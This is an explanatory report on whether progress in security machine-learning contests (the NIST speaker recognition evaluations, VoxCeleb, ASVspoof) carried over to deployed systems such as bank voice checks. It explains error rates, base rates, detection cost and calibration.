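# Shared tasks in security machine learning: when leaderboard progress carried over to deployment, and what this means for AI safety benchmarks

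## How a shared task works and what counts as success in use

A shared task is a contest in which many research teams work on the same problem with the same data, rules and scoring. Researchers also call it a challenge or an evaluation. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), a survey of the practice in language processing, describes such contests as organised by the research community itself. In computer security the problem is nearly always detection, such as deciding whether a voice is the account holder's, a face is a mask, a message is spam or a program is malicious. Teams have competed in public on these problems since the 1990s, while banks, phone makers and mail providers have put the same kinds of systems into service. Carry-over is the extent to which progress in the contests shows up in those systems, and it is much harder to measure than who won.

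*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the shared task format to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded early artificial-intelligence projects that promised a great deal and gave it no easy way to check progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, in which builders work on a narrow, concrete problem with public data and are scored on data they have not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, for work in speech recognition and machine translation.

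Freiesleben and Zezulka identify four parts of a modern shared task: a prediction problem, a data set split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a leaderboard (a public ranking of entries by score). A security contest must also specify who plays the attacker and what that person may do. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that much of a shared task's value comes from getting a community to agree, at least for a while, on what the problem is and what would count as solving it. That agreement is useful to researchers whether or not it matches the needs of an organization deploying the system, such as a bank.

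### One contest from start to finish

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run Speaker Recognition Evaluations since 1996. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes the 2024 edition as the latest. NIST (2024) published a complete plan for that edition, so readers can see every stage.

A shared task begins with a sponsor's question. Gonzalez-Rodriguez, whose Madrid laboratory has entered NIST's speaker recognition evaluations, describes in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (2014) how NIST weighed its sponsors' priorities against entrants' suggestions and then designed new recordings to suit. In 2024 the question was whether a particular person is present in a test recording, given a sample of their speech, a photograph, or both. Each pairing of a sample with a test recording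 is called a trial.

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects and licenses language data for research, recruited people outside North America to phone friends and relatives and to film themselves talking, in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. NIST drew a development set from these recordings, which covered 20 people and included the answers, and a separate test set. Every team had to enter a fixed condition, training its speech models only on listed recordings, so that NIST could compare methods on equal terms. Teams could also enter an open condition, where they could add any other data as long as they described it.

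Late in September the teams received the test recordings without the answers. Such a sealed test set hides the answers, and sometimes the contents, from entrants. NIST sealed only the answers. Teams ran their systems on their own machines and sent back a number for every trial. NIST relied on their promises not to listen to the recordings or use one trial to help decide another. Some organisers also seal the contents by having teams submit software, which the organisers run themselves.

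Results were scheduled for 8 November, and a team could see its own only after submitting a description of its system. NIST's summary charts omit team names, and a team may publish its own figures but may not advertise that it won. NIST has also tried a more public leaderboard. Gonzalez-Rodriguez reports that in a 2014 side challenge, a website immediately scored each entry on 40% of the test data and displayed every team's best result so far. This attracts newcomers but also tempts them to tune their systems to that 40%.

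The cycle ended in December with a workshop in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which teams had to attend or lose their place in future editions. NIST (2024) described it as a place to present findings, exchange ideas and give feedback for the next evaluation. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, count 11 teams from 26 organisations. Much of what teams learn at these meetings is each other's methods. Gonzalez-Rodriguez sees a benefit in this but also a drawback, because entries grow alike and risky new ideas have trouble competing with mature ones.

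"Impostor" in this literature usually means only that the organiser has paired one person's recording with another person's sample. The task's organisers did not ask anyone to deceive a system.

### Errors, thresholds and base rates

A speaker verification system might be tested on twenty trials, ten in which the right person is speaking and ten in which someone else is. The system gives each trial a score, and a higher score means more confidence in a match. The right speakers score 95, 91, 88, 84, 80, 77, 73, 66, 58 and 41. The others score 70, 62, 52, 47, 39, 33, 28, 21, 15 and 9. The two groups overlap, as they usually do in real systems, so the system will make some mistakes wherever the operator sets the threshold, the score above which the system accepts a speaker.

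| Threshold | Right speakers rejected | Miss rate | Others accepted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 60 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 75 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The miss rate is the share of true cases that the system fails to detect. The false-alarm rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags or accepts as true ones. At a threshold of 60, both rates are 20%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). The EER is convenient for ranking systems because it doesn't require anyone to decide which error is worse, but an operator has to make that decision. A bank guarding large transfers might choose a threshold of 75 and accept rejecting more genuine customers, while a shopping app might choose 50. A system's operating point is the threshold at which the operator runs it and the two error rates that result.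 Gonzalez-Rodriguez points out that systems with quite different error curves can have the same EER, so systems with equal EERs may perform very differently at the operating point that matters.

The operator also has to choose the threshold before knowing the correct answers. This is possible only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores accurately reflect the strength of the evidence. A system can separate voices well and still be poorly calibrated. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns that researchers who use the test data to choose a threshold may be unable to find the same operating point on live network traffic.

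Success in use also depends on the base rate, which is how common the system's target is among the cases it handles. Suppose a bank takes 1,000,000 calls, of which 1,000 come from impostors. A detector catches 95% of the impostors, so its misses are the 5% who get through, and it wrongly flags 1% of honest callers. Those rates would look very respectable in a contest. In use, the detector raises 950 true alarms and, from the 999,000 honest calls, 9,990 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are right.

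In general, with base rate π, detection rate d (one minus the miss rate) and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

On a test set in which half the calls come from impostors, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At the bank, catching every impostor would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the bank's alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one honest caller in a thousand.

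*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that because intrusions are rare, a system that watches computer logs for break-ins needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the others, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Nobody had studied how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson drew on research from power stations, mills and ships, and concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

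The base rate can also change which of two systems a buyer should prefer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, considers a case where 1% of images are synthetic. About 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble of several detectors, because the ensemble raises false alarms 9.4 times as often. This reversed the practical conclusion of the study's comparison.

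### Four kinds of carry-over

Someone who says that a contest "worked" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Adoption, meaning that the winning method goes into products, is the easiest kind of success to establish. Product documentation, published code or papers by a company's own engineers would show it, but they would not show that the product works well. Companies also tend to adopt the underlying method rather than the full winning entry. Gonzalez-Rodriguez notes that speaker-recognition teams form large consortia and submit combinations of many systems, sometimes tens of them, which the rules allow but which are unrealistic for use. A company may take only one component of such an entry.

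A buyer usually wants score carry-over, meaning that the test score predicts the error rate in use. Showing this requires measuring errors in service, at the operator's real operating point and with reliable knowledge of which callers or files were genuine, and comparing the result with the contest score. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score by itself estimates a model's average error on new cases if the test data are independent of the models, if test cases and new cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough test cases. In security, the fixed distribution is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because attackers have a strong incentive to change what they send once a detector is in use.

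Rank carry-over is a weaker standard. It requires only that the better system in the contest is also the better one in use, whatever the error rates. That may be enough for a buyer choosing between two suppliers. Evidence for it would be several systems that rank in the same order in the contest and later on live or fresh data. Results from image recognition, outside security, are encouraging. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, largely repeats on other data sets, including one that researchers built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Accuracy figures do not repeat, even between similar sets. But nobody was altering those photographs to get past the models, so the finding may not extend to spam or malware.

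In contests that score attacks, attack carry-over means that a winning attack also works on a live system. A demonstration against a deployed service would show this, provided the attacker had only an outsider's access. Contest rules can allow more than that, such as a copy of the detector or thousands of attempts without penalty. Even if an attack works on a live system, real attackers might never use it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the powerful algorithmic attacks in the research literature with abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics.

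### Why the evidence is scarce

Operators hold most of the evidence about how well systems work in use, but they rarely publish error rates. A bank that published its miss rate would tell fraudsters how likely they are to succeed. Often the bank cannot know the rate, because an impostor who gets through without prompting a complaint is recorded as a genuine customer. False alarms are easier to count because honest callers complain about them.

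Attackers do not report their attacks, and their targets may not be sure what happened. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and about 17% said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Only five described something that the researchers could class as an attack on the machine learning itself. Two of these five described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Others left the description blank or wrote "no details". The researchers recruited largely through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages are rough.

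Academic papers often don't address the gap between laboratory results and performance in deployment. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. They also surveyed the researchers who wrote those papers, and 92% of those who responded agreed that this is common in the field.

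In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe the databases to which health providers and manufacturers must report adverse events. One of these databases helped to reveal heart inflammation in some recipients of COVID-19 vaccines, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for young men. Security mostly lacks such reporting, and there is no obvious equivalent that records each voice check's or spam filter's misses and false alarms. Evidence on whether leaderboard progress carried over to deployment comes instead from sources such as independent product trials, fresh recordings from the internet, researchers' attacks on live services and occasional accounts from operators.

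### The series

The series differ most in where the data come from and whether anyone plays the attacker. When the organisers make the fakes beforehand, the attack generally cannot respond to the entrants' detectors. CAPTCHAs, in the last row, are puzzles that websites use to try to keep out automated programs, so the entrants in that series play the attacker.

| Series | Years | Organiser | Source of the data | Do attackers take part? |
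|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations | 1996 onwards; latest 2024 | NIST | Phone calls and, later, videos from recruited speakers | No |
| VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge | 2019–2023 | University of Oxford and partners | Videos of celebrities on YouTube | No |
| ASVspoof (fake voices) | 2015–2024 | International group of speech researchers | Existing speech collections, plus fakes from organisers and invited laboratories | Contributors make the fakes in advance |
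| LivDet (fake fingerprints, later irises and faces) | 2009 onwards | Clarkson University, University of Cagliari and partners | Live samples and fakes from the organisers | Organisers make the fakes in advance |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | 2019–2020 | Facebook and partners | Videos of paid actors, some with swapped faces | Organisers make the fakes in advance |
| TREC Spam Track | 2005–2007 | NIST's Text Retrieval Conference | Public and private mail collections | No; the spam is real but old |
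| EMBER (a public malware data set) | 2018 onwards | Endgame, a security company | Features of harmful and harmless Windows programs | No |
| Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition | 2019–2022 | Security companies and Microsoft | Malware samples from the organisers | Yes, as entrants |
| CAPTCHA-solving contests | Early 2000s onwards | Universities and companies | Puzzles of the kind that websites use | Yes, as entrants |

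## Speaker verification: the NIST evaluations, the VoxCeleb challenge and voice checks in banks

Speaker verification has the longest record of any problem in the table. In *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, Greenberg (2024) counts about 20 evaluations, the first of which, in 1996, had 10 systems and 4,000 trials. Recent ones have typically involved hundreds of systems and millions of trials. Banks began using voice checks on their phone lines during the same period, so this is a good case for studying whether progress in the evaluations carried over to deployment, although the methods are much easier to trace than the error rates.

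NIST deliberately made the 2024 trials difficult. A system received roughly 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech from the person it had to recognise, and in some trials three such samples. The test recording contained between about 5 and 60 seconds of speech. The sample might come from a phone call and the test recording from a video, or the person might speak French in one and Tunisian Arabic in the other. When the two recordings came from different people, both were always of the same gender, which removed the easiest rejections.

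### The detection cost

For every trial, a team submits a log-likelihood ratio, or LLR:

LLR(s) = ln [ P(s | the person is present) / P(s | the person is absent) ]

Here s is the test recording. An LLR of 0 means that the recording is equally probable whether or not the person is present, and an LLR of 4.6 means that it is about 99 times as probable if the person is present. The LLR covers only the evidence in the recording, so the user has to supply the prior probability that the person is present. That probability is very different for someone searching thousands of recordings for one voice than for a bank taking a call from a customer.

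NIST supplies those odds for the contest, along with the cost of each kind of error. C_miss is the cost of a miss, C_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and P_target is the assumed share of trials in which the right person is speaking. The detection cost at a threshold θ is

C_miss × P_target × P_miss(θ) + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × P_fa(θ),

where P_miss and P_fa are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. NIST then divides this by the lowest cost that a system could achieve without listening to anything. At NIST's settings, such a system would reject everybody, at a cost of C_miss × P_target. The division leaves a simpler expression, the normalised cost:

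P_miss(θ) + β × P_fa(θ), with β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − P_target) / P_target.

A perfect system scores 0 and a system that rejects everybody scores 1. In 2024 NIST set both costs to 1 and used two values of P_target, 0.01 and 0.005, which give β values of 99 and 199. Suppose a system misses 5% of the right speakers and falsely accepts 0.1% of the others at both thresholds. Its costs are 0.05 + 99 × 0.001 = 0.149 and 0.05 + 199 × 0.001 = 0.249, and its score is their mean, 0.199. (In reality the stricter threshold would miss a few more of the right speakers and accept fewer of the others.) At the first setting, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% adds as much to the cost as a miss rate of 9.9%.

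NIST also fixes the thresholds at ln β, or about 4.6 and 5.3. These follow from the costs. Accepting a speaker has the lower expected cost when C_fa × (1 − P_target) × P(s | absent) is smaller than C_miss × P_target × P(s | present), which rearranges to a likelihood ratio greater than β. A system with accurate LLRs therefore makes the best possible decisions at those thresholds without tuning.

For the audio track, NIST calculates the score separately for eight groups of trials and averages the results. The groups are the combinations of male or female speakers, matching or different sources, and matching or different languages. A system therefore can't make up for failing on phone-to-video comparisons by doing well on a much larger number of easy trials.

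A bank would have to put its own numbers into the formula. In the earlier example, one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, so P_target is 0.999. If admitting an impostor costs the bank 5,000 times as much as turning away a customer, β is only about 5. The same system, with its 5% of misses and 0.1% of false acceptances, would then score 0.055, of which 0.05 would come from rejected customers. The bank would reach NIST's β of 99 only if it considered one admitted impostor as bad as about 99,000 rejected customers. Two systems could easily rank in the opposite order under those two values of β.

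### Why calibration counts

NIST reports two versions of the cost. The actual cost uses the thresholds fixed in advance. The minimum cost uses whichever threshold works best once the answers are known, so it measures how well a system separates voices, regardless of where its builders would have set the threshold. The difference between the two is due to poor calibration. NIST ranks systems on the actual cost because a user has to set a threshold before the calls come in.

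The gap between minimum and actual cost can be large. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, describes the entry from Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team had recordings of only 20 speakers that resembled the test, and used them to adapt the part of the system that compares two voices. When the team also calibrated on scores from those 20 speakers, the scores were better than they would be on new speakers. One of its systems separated voices well, with a minimum cost of 0.379 on the test set, but its actual cost was 1.04, slightly worse than that of a system that rejects everybody.

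The team found a simple remedy only after the evaluation. It split the 20 speakers into two halves, adapted the system on one half and collected scores on the other, then did the reverse. Calibrating on those scores lowered the actual cost to 0.395. The team's submission had scored 0.457 using a blend of several calibrations, because the team was unsure which to trust. Rohdin, reporting on another team's entry, likewise found that calibration that accounted for the recording condition reduced the loss in performance when sample and test came from different sources.

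Many other contests don't score calibration. The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge used the EER and the minimum cost, both of which are computed at thresholds chosen using the correct answers. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026), for a newer contest in which speakers may switch languages, also ranks teams by EER and uses the minimum cost to break ties. A team can win either contest without knowing what threshold a customer should use.

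### Better methods and harder tests

Scores from successive NIST evaluations can't be compared directly to track progress, because NIST collected new data and changed the conditions. A group at Brno University of Technology, which had entered the evaluations since 2006, addressed this problem in *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT* (Matějka, Plchot and colleagues, 2020). The group rebuilt five generations of methods and ran them on the telephone parts of NIST test sets from 2004 to 2018. For each evaluation, it trained the systems only on data that had been available beforehand.

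The oldest of the five methods describes a voice as a statistical distribution over short slices of sound, known as a Gaussian mixture model. Its major weakness is that a different handset or phone line also changes the sound. Two later methods model the effects of the line separately from those of the speaker. The fourth, the i-vector, compresses a whole recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, which a second model compares with the list for another recording. The fifth, the x-vector, also produces a list, called an embedding, but uses a neural network trained to tell thousands of speakers apart.

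The Brno results contradict the claim, made by sceptics in the field, that a simple model from the 1990s would do as well as a neural network if trained on today's quantities of data. The oldest method stopped improving after a modest amount of data, while x-vectors kept getting better. With only the data available in 2006, x-vectors on their own beat the combination of 11 systems that the group and its partners had submitted that year. However, they did poorly on the 2004 test, for which the available training data consisted of English phone calls but the test covered five languages. So the gains came from the methods, but only once there was enough data for them.

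The group also measured how much harder the tests had become. It trained every method on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube unrelated to NIST's data, and tested the trained systems on each NIST set. For most methods the error rose from one evaluation to the next. NIST had moved to recordings from outside the United States in languages other than English, and the average test recording had shrunk from more than two minutes of speech to about 35 seconds. The best published results on one part of the 2010 test had fallen below 1% EER, which Matějka and colleagues attribute partly to over-tuning of both the models and the choice of training data.

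By contrast, the Johns Hopkins and MIT team's main entries in 2024 had EERs of 5.96% in the fixed condition and 3.60% in the open one, with actual detection costs of 0.574 and 0.366. These figures are not evidence that systems got worse over fourteen years. The difference between the two conditions fits the wider pattern in 2024, since Greenberg and colleagues report that unrestricted training data brought significant gains. They also found that single systems were competitive with combinations of many, which is good for adoption.

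In 2026 Singer and colleagues broke down the 2024 audio results by amount of sample speech, source, language and number of people talking. The Johns Hopkins and MIT figures show why an average isn't enough. After the team improved its calibration, its open system had an actual cost of 0.269 when sample and test came from the same kind of source and 0.393 when one was a phone call and the other a video. A change of language mattered much less, raising the cost from 0.311 to 0.350. Adding the speaker's face helped far more than any refinement to the audio, and lowered the cost of the team's open entry to 0.087.

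Some people in the field are impatient with how entrants have used these evaluations. In its call for papers *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis*, the Odyssey 2026 speaker recognition workshop invited researchers to go beyond "tweaking parameters and adding yet another system to their fusion".

### VoxCeleb: the same test for five years

In the closed track of the VoxCeleb challenge, every team trained on the same set of roughly a million clips from 5,994 speakers. In the open track, teams could also train on any other data except the test data. To discourage tuning to the test set, the challenge limited each team to one submission a day, with a maximum of five in total in the first two years and ten after that.

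The VoxCeleb organisers included the 2019 trials in every later test set, a practice few contests have copied. This let Huh, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge*, compare five years of winners on identical trials. They also ran one unchanged baseline system on each year's full test.

| Year | Closed-track winner, EER on the 2019 test | Open-track winner, EER on the 2019 test | Fixed baseline, EER on that year's test |
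|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.42% | 1.26% | 1.29% |
| 2020 | 0.83% | 0.80% | 5.01% |
| 2021 | 0.57% | 0.57% | 5.00% |
| 2022 | 0.90% | 0.69% | 5.26% |
| 2023 | 0.58% | 0.47% | 5.45% |

In the closed track, the winning EER fell from 1.42% in 2019 to 0.58% by 2021. The later improvement came in the open track, where the 2023 winner reached 0.47%, two thirds below the 2019 closed-track winner. Open-track teams used large speech models that other researchers had already trained on unlabelled audio.

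The organisers made the test harder over time, so the same baseline software had an error rate of 1.29% on the 2019 set and 5.45% on the 2023 set. In 2020 they added film dialogue, where actors disguise their voices and show more emotion than in interviews. In 2021 they added more pairs in languages other than English, and in 2022 they added pairs of recordings of the same person at very different ages. The 2023 open-track winner scored 1.30% on that year's test, almost the same as the baseline's score on the 2019 test, so five years of progress roughly offset the added difficulty.

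One of the 2022 additions dealt with a possible shortcut, an accidental feature of the data that reveals the answer. Most pairs of different speakers in the VoxCeleb training data came from different videos, so a system could learn to tell speakers apart by the background sound instead of their voices. The organisers added pairs of different people talking in the same video, where the background doesn't help. A bank would have the same problem if its system had learned to recognise the room a customer usually calls from.

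Huh and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the trials for each leading entry and recalculated the EER each time. The 95% confidence intervals had an average width of 23.6% of the EER, or roughly 0.51% to 0.65% for an entry at 0.58%. The fall from 1.42% is much larger than that range. The difference between first and second place in the 2023 closed track, 0.58% against 0.59%, is too small to show which entry was better. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the resampling treated trials as independent when many share a speaker.

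### From celebrity interviews to telephones

Speaker verification can make far more errors on different recordings than the roughly one in 200 that a buyer might infer from these tables. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) took a publicly released model with an EER of 0.76% on a standard VoxCeleb test. After they tuned it on telephone speech, its EER on the 2024 NIST data was 8.06%.

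Rankings didn't hold up well either. The researchers compared four models, two released and two of their own. The released models had the lowest error on VoxCeleb, at 0.76% and 1.11%, and the highest on the NIST data, at 8.06% and 8.10%. The model with the highest VoxCeleb error, 2.42%, had an error of 7.59% on the NIST data. It had been trained on speech that the researchers degraded to sound like a phone line. The NIST figures are close together, so they are weak evidence that the ranking reverses, but they are certainly no evidence that it carries over. ReDimNet, a network design that had led on VoxCeleb, is a clearer case. When trained on NIST's own telephone data, it had an EER of 14.33%, compared with 10.18% for the best of the more conventional networks.

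Training data from the web did carry over to phone calls. Barahona and colleagues trained one model on YouTube speech from about 111,000 people before tuning it on phone calls. Its equal error rate (EER) on the NIST test was 7.59%, compared with 10.41% for a similar network trained only on the permitted telephone data. Tuning on longer stretches of speech lowered the YouTube-trained model's EER to 6.47%. A phone company or bank can therefore build on VoxCeleb-style research, but can't learn much from it about the error rate of the finished system.

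*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this more broadly, running 18 publicly available models on more than nine million trials across 11 kinds of condition, such as short recordings, distant microphones, overlapping speakers, accents and ageing. The best model had an average EER of 9.96%, while another system built on the same underlying speech model had a reported EER of 0.14% on a standard VoxCeleb test. Even the strongest models had EERs of 20% to 22% on accents and dialects, and 26% to 27% when the type of speech changed, such as from an interview to singing or drama.

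These figures are worse than a customer would experience, because the models were tested as released, whereas a supplier would adapt its system to a bank's phone lines. The recordings are also public ones rather than live calls. The lack of tuning matters less for the study's evidence on whether rankings carry over. Shangguan and colleagues measured how far two test sets agreed on the order of the 18 models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two sets of recordings made years apart agreed at 0.94, but a VoxCeleb test and a Chinese collection, both of speech from public media, agreed at only 0.13. How well a leaderboard identifies the right supplier for a bank therefore seems to depend heavily on whose voices it includes.

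### Into products and courtrooms

The methods spread quickly, in large part because of the evaluations. Workshops between evaluations turned winning ideas into shared software. A 2010 workshop in Brno produced the BOSARIS toolkit for calibrating and combining speaker recognition scores, which Matějka and colleagues describe as still widely used a decade later. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the x-vector, and a public recipe in Kaldi, a free speech toolkit, let other groups build their own. Companies also took part in the teams. The Brno group's partners over the years included Agnitio, Nuance and Omilia, which all worked on voice technology, and staff of Phonexia and Omilia helped produce the 2024 entry that Barahona and colleagues describe.

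Forensic work best shows what happened next, because examiners use named software that researchers can test. Police and courts increasingly use automatic speaker recognition, for example to compare the voice on a threatening call with a suspect's. The LLR suits this purpose well because it lets an expert report how strongly the recording supports one explanation over the other, and leave the court to weigh the rest of the case.

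Harrington, Hughes and Harrison (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, tested VOCALISE, a program that forensic examiners have used widely in casework. The program offered three generations of methods that had gone through the NIST evaluations, and the researchers added a newer fourth. They tested the methods on mobile phone calls by 48 British men, recorded on different days and supplied by the UK government, and calibrated each method on recordings of another 50 men from the same collection.

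| Method, oldest first | EER on the British phone calls |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture model | 44.5% |
| i-vector | 23.5% |
| x-vector | 3.0% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 7.0% |

For the first three methods, this is about the best evidence the field has that progress in the evaluations carried over. Each successive method also performed better on realistic forensic material, and the improvement is large. An examiner who switched from the oldest method, which did little better than guessing, to x-vectors would have gained a usable tool.

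ECAPA-TDNN had outperformed x-vectors on standard benchmarks, but in this test its error rate was more than twice that of x-vectors. Harrington and colleagues suspect that telephone-quality audio is the reason. The published versions that did so well were trained on higher-quality audio, while both neural systems in this test were trained on telephone-quality speech. The study used only one set of 48 men, so it can't settle the matter. It does show that an examiner who upgraded because of a leaderboard could have ended up with a worse system.

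The averages also hid a few bad recordings. X-vectors separated 38 of the 48 men perfectly from everyone else. Of the other ten, eight had a single problem file, in which the man was, for example, further from the microphone or straining his voice. A court cares about the two recordings in its case, and an examiner who knows only the overall EER can't say whether one of them is a problem file. Harrington and colleagues connect this to complaints at a 2024 workshop panel that researchers in the field concentrate on benchmark exercises and move together to whichever method scores best.

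### Voice checks on the phone line

Banks adopted speaker verification mainly as a replacement for passwords and security questions. ITPro's *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking* reports that Barclays decided to enrol all its telephone customers automatically, with a chance to opt out. A Barclays executive called each person's voice "as unique as a fingerprint". According to AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, the Irish bank asks customers to say "My Voice is my Password" instead of answering security questions.

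Verifying a caller from a fixed phrase like AIB's is a different task from the one NIST tests, where speakers talk freely and a system has to recognise them whatever they say. A fixed phrase makes verification easier because the bank can compare recordings of the same words, but it provides only a couple of seconds of speech. In the OpenSVBench tests of free speech, the average EER on short VoxCeleb recordings was 31.2% at half a second and 4.7% at three seconds. A bank could learn how far a fixed phrase makes up for the short recording only by measuring it on its own callers, so a NIST score would be of limited help.

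The more serious omission is deliberate imitation. The impostors in both the NIST and VoxCeleb trials were other speakers who weren't trying to fake the right person's voice. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% in these contests means about one stranger in a thousand would get through by accident. It doesn't measure the risk from someone who has copied the customer's voice, and there is no reason to expect both risks to fall together. A system improves by relying more on the features that distinguish one voice from another, which a good copy reproduces. Detecting fake voices became a separate problem with its own contest, ASVspoof.

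A fixed phrase makes this worse, since an attacker knows in advance which words to fake.

Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how, in 2023, Joseph Cox of Vice used a synthetic copy of his own voice to pass the phone check at Lloyds Bank, and could then see his balance and recent transactions. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar success the same year. Both journalists were outsiders attacking live services, so they showed that such an attack was possible, but not how often it works. Cox was attacking his own account, so he already had his own details and unlimited recordings of his voice.

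In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. Banks respond that they use voice as one factor among several. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Jim Mortensen of the advisory firm Datos Insights says the industry has long known that fakes can fool voice checks. He recommends combining voice with a PIN or security question, software that looks for fakes, and signals such as how a customer types. Stearns Bank told the same publication that it combines biometric checks with other factors and with warnings about changes of device.

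The answer is reasonable up to a point. If a voice check and a PIN each stop 90% of impostors, and their failures are independent, together they stop 99%. But a criminal who has copied someone's voice has probably collected some personal details too, so the true figure would be lower. The answer also fits poorly with how banks introduced the technology. Barclays said that voice security could "cut out that part of the call completely", meaning the password, and AIB told customers that they needn't answer security questions on every call. Where voice replaced an older check, the bank has the same number of layers as before.

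Published fraud figures don't establish how well the checks perform. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that voice fraud in banking rose roughly 30% in 2025, and cites earlier data in which about one banking call in 750 set off a fraud warning. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many of the warnings were right and how many impostors set off none. Voice fraud also includes scams that involve no voice check, such as the magazine's leading example, in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer.

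American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in the spring of 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and were changing their processes, and 20% had no formal plan.

Despite these problems, banks have not generally abandoned voice checks. Bank of Ireland announced in 2024, after the Lloyds demonstration, that it would add them as part of an upgrade costing more than €34 million. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* lists better fraud protection and shorter waits as the expected benefits. In August 2026, AIB's website still invited customers to use their voice as their password. Jakimenko (2026), in the opinion article *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the European Union's AI Act has a major gap where rules on identity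 verification should be. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* described an industry struggling to establish trust when software can imitate a customer's voice, face and behaviour.

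## Detecting fake voices: the ASVspoof challenges and tests on real recordings

In 2015, a group of speech researchers started the ASVspoof challenges to cover deliberate imitation, which the speaker verification contests had left out. Entrants build detectors that separate genuine speech from fakes, either to protect voice checks like the ones banks use or to help people judge recordings they find online. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that cloning a voice now takes only a few seconds of recorded speech, and that listeners can no longer tell the best fakes from real speech. Detectors that reached very low error rates on the organisers' recordings often did little better than guessing on recordings that other people collected.

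### Five editions

An entrant's system gives each recording a score, and a higher score means that the speech is more likely to be genuine.

| Edition | Fakes in the test set | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic speech, and speech converted from one voice to another | EER |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings | EER |
| 2019 | Synthetic and converted speech, some of it from neural networks; simulated replays | Tandem cost |
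| 2021 | The 2019 fakes sent over phone networks; replays in real rooms; compressed fakes like those found online | Tandem cost; EER for the online fakes |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Synthetic and converted speech, some of it altered to fool detectors or verifiers | Detection cost |

The 2019 edition became the field's standard test. Its genuine speech came from about 100 people recorded in a studio. Six speech-generating programs supplied the training fakes and 13 supplied the test fakes, and *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes all 13 as absent from training. Holding programs back tests whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar fakes. Researchers have since reported EERs of 1% or less for leading systems, although Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, suspect that shortcuts explain these low rates.

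In 2021 the organisers sent the 2019 fakes through real phone networks, and *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that the 54 teams' detectors coped well. The organisers also added a set of online fakes from more than 100 generation methods. Detectors withstood the compression in this set to some extent, but they didn't generalise from one source of recordings to another. Replay detectors had similar trouble generalising from simulated rooms to real ones. The organisers' results already suggested that a low error rate depended on where the recordings came from.

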